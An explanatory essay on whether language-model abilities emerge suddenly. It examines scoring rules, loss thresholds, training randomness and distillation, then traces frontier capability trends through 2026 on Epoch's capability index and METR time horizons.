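*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier papers and plots scores against training compute on a logarithmic scale. Scores stay at the level of guessing, sometimes while compute grows by several powers of ten, and then rise sharply. The table gives the smallest model that showed each ability.

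| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating guesswork on MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from written steps on mathematics word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
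| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row shows that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on this test at any size when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute.

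These thresholds describe models from 2020 to 2022, and developers have since lowered several of them. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored above 60% on MMLU with only 3.8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues had expected this. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than random guessing, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggested that PaLM had better training data, with more code and more languages. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on the task.

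### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If a point requires the whole answer to be right, and errors are independent, then

chance of scoring a point ≈ p^L

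For an answer of ten tokens:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

The first and last columns improve steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Since p equals e^(−loss), the middle column is e^(−L × loss), so even a smooth power law in the loss produces a steep curve for long answers. Small tests make the curve look even steeper, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will usually score exactly zero on 100 questions.

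Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying 2-digit numbers and adding 4-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, the ability to do arithmetic seemed to appear suddenly as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct each answer, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the stricter measure. The gap in model sizes also contributes to the apparent jump. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest, so any improvement between them looks like a single step.

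They also examined BIG-Bench, where researchers had labelled emergent abilities by hand. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under two scoring rules: an exact match with the right answer, and a point for giving the right option the highest probability. Both rules are common, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use them. A more convincing result is that the jumps Google's LaMDA models showed on several multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

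Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image-recognition networks. The networks improved smoothly with size when each image counted separately, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a point required classifying several images in a row correctly. This confirms that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every jump in language models. The researchers say that large models may still have emergent abilities.

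### Thresholds that remain

Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists doubted the argument had ruled out emergence. The formula p^L doesn't cover multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the score can still stay at the level of guessing as models grow over a wide range of sizes. Wei and colleagues had raised this point in 2022. They had also measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the scores would rise.

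Partial credit can also measure the wrong thing, because a program with one wrong token may not run and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. For such tasks, the steep curve shows the performance users get, and the smooth curve is useful mainly for predicting that performance.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a school mathematics test), all three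 models scored about as well as guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

On the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the right option, a measure with no cutoff. The Brier score improved earlier, but it was still no better than that of a model that gives each of the four options 25%. A model can get that far by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses, without learning anything about the subject. The same effect may partly explain why LaMDA's Brier curves are smooth. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve rather than a sudden jump, since scores rose gradually past the threshold.

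A threshold in loss becomes a threshold in size only if the amount of training text is fixed. Du and colleagues write the loss at a fixed number of tokens as L_∞ + (N₀ / N)^α, where L_∞ is the loss of an unlimited model and N₀ and α are constants. If the ability appears at a loss of η, the model needs

N ≥ N₀ × (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

With more text, L_∞ falls and so does the required size. Under the Chinchilla law with the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 106 billion tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter model after 1.4 trillion, while a model with fewer than 0.8 billion parameters never reaches it. (Losses on different text aren't comparable, so these numbers don't apply to Du and colleagues' models.) Overtraining can thus give a small model an ability that once seemed to require a large one, unless the model is too small.

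### The part played by chance

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

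At many sizes, most runs had either high or low accuracy, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, with one exception at the smallest sizes. Suppose this share is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four successive sizes. The average score climbs steadily, but most runs fail at the second size and most succeed at the third. A developer who trains one model at each size will see a jump at a size that depends on chance.

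Zhao and colleagues found a real minimum size. No run succeeded at the smallest size, and highly accurate ones appeared abruptly when the network reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most runs succeeded only at considerably larger sizes, so a single run at each size would have overestimated the minimum. The runs still split into two groups when the researchers replaced whole-answer accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so smoother scoring doesn't remove every jump.

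Training 80 large language models from scratch would be too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level in every run when the questions made up 10% of the text. Adding MMLU questions thus had much the same effect as using a larger model.

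The copies that scored near zero failed because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, so a jump on MMLU may partly reflect the model learning to answer with a letter. Du and colleagues' results suggest that format isn't the whole explanation, because scores on a reading test with a similar format rose from the start. The Qwen copies shared most of their weights, and runs independent from the beginning may vary in other ways.

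Two more recent studies found abrupt changes in models far smaller than those in commercial use. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when a model learned which earlier tokens it needed for the task. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

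A task can also require a minimum number of layers for mathematical reasons. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer with too few layers can't solve, however researchers score it. The problem is artificial, and it is unknown how many practical tasks share this property. Writing out intermediate steps may get around such a limit, since the model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes.

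### Predicting a jump

If a small model fails at a task only because its training text contained too few examples, additional training on that task should reveal the ability. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses this idea for forecasting. The researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of task data and model the score as flat until the pretraining loss falls below a certain point, then rising in a straight line. More task data shifts that point toward weaker models. They fit a curve to this shift and extend it back to almost no task data to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will begin to succeed from a few examples in its prompt.

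The method has nothing to extrapolate if fine-tuning doesn't help any of the available models. This would happen with the retrieval problem if all the models had too few layers. The method therefore works best for abilities that small models could already learn.

In a related explanation quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute apparent emergence to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. On this view, a small model may fail a test because it can't use the examples, even if it could do the task after training on it.

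Reinforcement learning might also produce sudden gains. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will solve only 1.6% of the problems at least once, but one that succeeds 5% of the time will solve 56%. Progress could therefore be very slow at first, then speed up sharply. DeepSeek's early experiments fit this pattern, since reinforcement learning barely improved its small models on competition mathematics but worked well on large ones.

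There is less evidence that gains are sudden within a single run. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift in reasoning models from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. But *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which more compute for reinforcement learning brought diminishing gains in the share of problems solved. That share is an average over many problems, so it could still hide sudden gains on individual ones.

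### Many small jumps can make a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory in which abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. The theory is named after its units of learning, called quanta, and is unrelated to quantization in the sense of storing weights in fewer bits, so "the discrete-skills model" is a clearer name. It assumes that predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills and facts, that a network either has each one or doesn't, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first.

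Rank the skills by how often they are needed. The theory assumes that their frequencies follow a power law:

p_k ∝ k^(−(α + 1))

where p_k is the share of tokens that depend on skill k. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, a network with the first n skills has an avoidable loss proportional to the combined frequency of all the others:

avoidable loss ∝ Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ constant × ∫_n^∞ k^(−(α + 1)) dk ∝ n^(−α)

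If each skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n = N / C skills, so

avoidable loss ∝ N^(−α)

This is the size term of the Chinchilla law. With that law's exponent, α = 0.348, a network that learns ten times as many skills removes 55% of its avoidable loss. Once it has learned 10,000 skills, the next one removes only about 0.003% of the remaining avoidable loss, too little to notice on a chart of total loss. But a test that depends on that skill would jump from failure to success.

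Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a smooth power law.

The theory fits real text less well. In the open Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the theory can explain a sharp curve by one skill and a gradual curve by many.

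The theory also predicts how loss falls as training data grows. If a network must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the number of skills it learns from D examples grows as D^(1/(α + 1)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α + 1)). With α = 0.348, the exponent for data should be 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, gives model size and training steps the same exponent, which is closer to the measured values of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

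Researchers still use the basic idea. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to cases where developers run out of new text and repeat what they have. Repetition doesn't add rare skills to the text, so the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its parameter count and the amount of unique text. Making a model larger therefore helps less when unique text is scarce.

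### Whether distillation moves the threshold

In the discrete-skills model, a small network lacks an ability because the skills behind it are too rare in its training text, and more common skills take up its capacity. Training on a teacher's text can change which skills are common. With α = 0.348, making a skill 22 times more frequent moves it to a tenth of its former rank, where a model a tenth the size can learn it. Zhao and colleagues' experiment with MMLU questions supports the general idea, although they added exam questions rather than a teacher's answers.

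The new skill displaces others because the network has room for only so many. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, fits this pattern. It beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics by writing out long solutions, but did much worse on science and programming. In 2022, prompting models to write out their steps on much easier word problems helped only those with tens of billions of parameters. The size needed for this benefit has since fallen at least 40-fold. Distillation, better base models and longer training all contributed.

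DeepSeek came closer to isolating the teacher's effect by comparing two 7-billion-parameter models. The one distilled from R1 solved more than twice as many AIME problems as the one trained by reinforcement learning alone. But Bao and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter models learned mathematics about as well from reinforcement learning as from a teacher of their own size, so small models don't always need a larger teacher to learn it.

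The model size needed to follow instructions also fell, without the help of a larger teacher model. Wei and colleagues describe an early method that made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only when models reached about 68 billion. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models.

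Distillation cannot lower a true minimum, such as the number of layers the retrieval problem requires or the space needed to store facts. To measure how far distillation itself moves a threshold, researchers would have to train the same range of small models with and without a teacher, using equal compute and several seeds at each size. DeepSeek's comparison covers only a few sizes and doesn't equalize compute.

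Among models that have all learned from the same teacher, size still matters, but its effect is gradual. Laber and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on sums of up to 500 numbers. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the sum, much as p^L predicts:

chance of a right answer ≈ e^(−n / ν)

Here n is how many numbers the model has to add, and ν measures its ability. (The full formula also allows for some success on very long sums.) ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, and doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. By this formula, the smallest model gets 68% of ten-number sums right and the largest gets 97%. With a hundred numbers, the smallest gets 2% right and the largest gets 76%, so on a benchmark of long sums, only the larger models would appear able to add.

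## How steadily the best models have improved since 2023

On the broadest index of AI capability, the best score rose by less than three points between March 2023 and May 2024. It jumped in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Since then it has risen at a fairly constant rate, more than twice as fast as models without reasoning training had improved. The best scores on single benchmarks have risen much less regularly, and some went from near zero to near the maximum within months.

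### What the two main scales assume

The two most widely used measures of frontier progress are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Each combines many test results into one number per model, so whether the trend looks straight depends on how Epoch or METR defined that number.

The ECI follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Every model gets an ability θ, and every benchmark gets a difficulty b and a slope a, with values chosen to bring this formula as close as possible to the actual scores:

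expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Two models can be compared even if they have scores on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the formula predicts scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% for models rated 120, 130, 140, 150 and 160 on the ECI. Every ten points multiply the odds of a right answer by 7.4, so a rise from 2% to 12% counts the same as a rise from 50% to 88%. A straight line on the ECI therefore means the odds grow exponentially. The formula also assumes that a single ability explains all the scores. This is only roughly true of a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at everything else.

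Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

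Here t is how long a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 0.7, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

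On METR's current tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours in February 2026. Researchers plot horizons on a logarithmic axis. On an axis marked in hours, this growth looks like a flat line followed by a steep rise. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

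The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced some tasks and added longer ones in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raised the growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year (METR, 2026). The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, although the models themselves had not changed.

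### Eight curves tested on later models

A straight line can fit a stepped record very well, as the invented staircase in the first section showed. So Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) judged each curve by how well it predicted models released after those it was fitted to. The paper fitted a curve to the early releases, measured the curve's error over the next six months, then added one more release and repeated the process.

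They compared eight curves on four metrics. The simplest was a single straight line, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The other six were a line bent slightly upward by a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, a line with at most one break at a date chosen from the data, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The four metrics were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

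The pair of lines predicted best on every metric except WeirdML. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The speedup also held with daily values filled in between releases, which keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

The study gives stronger evidence that progress sped up than it gives about how it sped up. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual metrics, and they imply quite different futures. The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within the same few months: developers used more reinforcement learning, and models wrote out intermediate steps and spent more compute on each answer. The effects of these changes can't be separated by their timing.

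A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't targeted. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the rate of improvement.

### The record, model by model

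Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI later estimated a rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for other models. The table lists every model that set a new record in that data. The last row adds GPT-6 Astra's rounded score of 167, taken from Epoch AI's page on the model in September 2026. All the scores predate November, when the index's statistical model changed.

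| Release date | Model | ECI | Gain | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | – | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 0.3 | 352 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 1.1 | 40 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
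| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
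| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 4.5 | 86 |

The record rose 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. It rose 24 points from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, which took a little over 20 months, or about 14 points a year.

The slow progress at the start is less certain than the later jump to o1. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so GPT-4o may have been no better than GPT-4 or several points better. The interval for o1 starts at 140.9, almost eleven points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

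The two largest steps, o1-mini and o1, account for 31% of the total gain but only a seventh of the time. It is reasonable to count them as one step because both came from the same advance. Their share is well below the 50% in the invented staircase and the 72% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the Transformer in training efficiency.

Reasoning models have gained more from their faster rate of improvement than from their initial jump. When the first ones appeared, the line fitted to reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, a jump worth about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the older line is extended to June 2026, the gap grows to about 18 points, and the initial jump accounts for about a quarter of it.

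Reasoning training may not explain all of the faster improvement, because models without it were also improving faster. Their record rose by 8.8 points in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, or 11 points a year. The average of 6 points a year also includes the nearly flat period before GPT-4o. Better data or more training compute could have sped up improvement in both kinds of model.

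The starting point also matters, because GPT-4 was itself a jump. The June 2023 version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores 113, about 13 points below GPT-4. Starting a series just after that jump makes the next year look especially slow. But the April study included the original GPT-3.5 from March 2022 in its ECI data, and a fit with two lines still predicted best.

METR's time horizons also stayed flat at first and then grew quickly. The original GPT-4, its November 2023 version and Claude 3 Opus all had horizons of about four minutes, so there was no visible progress for a year. The horizon then grew about 180-fold in the 23 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every three months.

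The two records agree less well on individual models. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February 2026. Codex scores 1.2 points higher on the ECI, but its time horizon on METR's tasks is six and a half hours, little more than half that of Opus. The size of the improvement from one model to the next therefore depends a good deal on the measure.

### Pauses that looked like plateaus

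Between late 2023 and mid-2024, many observers thought progress had stalled. GPT-4 held the ECI record for 352 days, more than three times as long as any later model in the table. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by only 0.3 points.

Other developers were still improving quickly, though the record doesn't show it. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored seven points higher less than eight months later. Rivals were catching up with GPT-4 while OpenAI had not yet released a clearly better model. Small gains in the best score resumed in the spring of 2024, but only the reasoning models scored well above GPT-4.

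GPT-4.5 caused a second scare in February 2025. OpenAI had built it without reasoning training, and it scored 137.6, five points below o1, which was already ten weeks old. But that was a record for models without reasoning training, and two points above their trend line. GPT-4.5 disappointed because the older approach, though still working, had fallen behind. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 raised the top score again within seven weeks.

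Since then a new record has usually come within about two months, but some records added little. In the 103 days after GPT-5 came out, the record rose by only 0.3 points, which left it 3.7 points below the trend line. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro then added 4.8 points within 23 days and brought it back to the line. From June to September 2026 no model in the ECI data beat Claude Fable 5, until GPT-6 Astra did so by 4.5 points.

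Every reasoning model that set a record by June 2026 was within 2.2 points of the fitted line when it came out, which is about two months of progress. Even so, someone who looked only at the months before Gemini 3 Pro could have announced a plateau, and three weeks later an acceleration. A real slowdown would therefore take much longer than one quarter to show up in this data.

### Why single benchmarks jump

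OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1. The table compares their published results, taken from The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* and, for GPQA Diamond, from CIOL's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2 As Competition With Google’s Gemini Intensifies*. In ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles, the model must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Odds of a right answer multiplied by |
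|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 17.6% | 52.9% | 5.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 88.1% | 92.4% | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.3% | 80.0% | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.8% | 55.6% | 1.2 |

The two models differ by 3.7 points on the ECI, about three months of progress at the recent rate. The improvement was far larger on ARC-AGI-2 than on the programming tests, where it was routine.

Some of this unevenness follows from the S-shaped curve, which is steepest where the best models get about half the questions right. On the invented benchmark above, steady progress of 14 points a year would take the score from 12% to 88% in 17 months, with little change before or after. A steeper slope of 0.5 would shorten that to seven months. But the curve doesn't fully explain the rise on ARC-AGI-2, because the odds of a correct answer, which allow for the S-shape, also rose far more there than on the other tests.

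Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the company's own model. The ECI rose by 12.5 points between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, a large gain but far less dramatic than going from failing almost every problem to solving almost all of them. FrontierMath Tier 4 is now of little use for measuring further progress.

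The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into small interactive games without instructions, rose from 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026 to 30% in July. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that figure using OpenAI-designed software features for managing the model's context. The same model scored 62.7% on the same day with the foundation's standard software, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the software around the model.

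An index that averages many tests smooths out jumps on individual tests, because they rarely happen on every test at once. If the score on one of twenty equally weighted tests rises by 35 points and the others don't change, the average rises by 1.75 points. When the tests vary in difficulty, scores on some are rising quickly at any given time, while scores on others are still near zero or already near the maximum. New, harder tests replace those with scores near the maximum.

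Averaging can't remove a jump that affects many tests, though. The rise in late 2024 is clear in the ECI because reasoning models improved on a wide range of benchmarks within a few months. Where the index is smooth, it rules out large general jumps but not sudden gains in particular skills, so it is not very reassuring for someone worried about one dangerous ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

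### Releases since October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, together with Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model for approved organizations, with fewer safeguards. The trend line fitted to reasoning models up to June gives 168.0 for that week. If the trend still holds, the next record should fall between 164.5 and 174.1, a range equal to eight months of progress, so a single new score would rarely be enough to reject the trend.

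Anthropic's own results again seem to show uneven gains. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the software engineering test FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, released in September. Its score for reading charts rose from 44.8% to 73.4%. Mythos improved from 78.3% to 89.6% on Anthropic's test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities. However, Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that Mythos was roughly level with the older Opus 5.5 on the company's other security tests.

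OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 points on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. These gains are moderate, and companies choose which results to publish. Converting either company's figures into ECI points would require knowing how difficult the tests are for other models.

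AI systems that speed up AI research could eventually steepen the trend again. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that METR found Anthropic's internal models were roughly doubling the speed of the company's progress, though with many uncertainties. Through September, the slope of the ECI trend had not changed a second time. GPT-6 Astra scored less than two points above the trend line, well within the expected scatter.

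### Reasons for doubt

The tests that show the acceleration come mostly from programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately focused on them. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Models could therefore gain 14 points a year on the index while improving much more slowly at tasks such as judging a business plan.

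Evidence from other fields is limited. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, with less robust data. METR describes the trends as similarly exponential, but with very different horizons. In METR's programming tests, agents also do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggle to learn from experience on EBR-bench, which tests whether they get better at a complex board game by playing it.

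Some of the gain also comes from spending more on each answer. Five of the record-setters in the table are Pro versions of OpenAI models, which use more compute per answer than the standard versions. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 3.0 points higher than GPT-5.5, equal to two to three months of progress at the recent rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on another index and cost about 60% more per task. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved only half as fast at a fixed cost.

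But more spending doesn't explain the whole trend. The overall gain from o1 to Claude Fable 5 is the same without the Pro versions, though Fable 5 then beats the previous record by 3.8 points instead of 0.8. The newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy called Fable 5 a step change, and this larger gain may help explain why. Fable 5 also scored 4.8 points higher than Anthropic's previous best model, released twelve days earlier. If OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are right, some recent gains have come with large savings.

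Safeguards make recent scores harder to interpret. Fable 5's safeguards route some questions about security, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index, and that evaluators had to either count the older model's answers or treat these questions as failures. Either choice could make Fable 5 look less capable than it is.

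METR's time horizons can't show whether progress stayed steady in 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in May 2026. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and very capable models fail few of the current ones. METR's public list also had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

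This leaves an important forecast untested on METR's scale. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by September 2026, but its estimates are becoming less precise. The 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5.

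## How long smaller models take to match the best large ones

Smaller models have usually matched the best large ones within a year. Open-weight models of any size trail the frontier by about four to ten months on most tests, and models that fit on one consumer graphics card trail it by six to twelve. A company with a strong model can come close to it with a cheaper one within weeks. The lag varies, but the jump that reasoning models brought in late 2024 reached small models about half a year later.

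### How the leading models shrank after GPT-4

Until 2023, the best language models grew with every generation. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) argued that this growth had since reversed. If the trend had continued, the leading models of December 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion.

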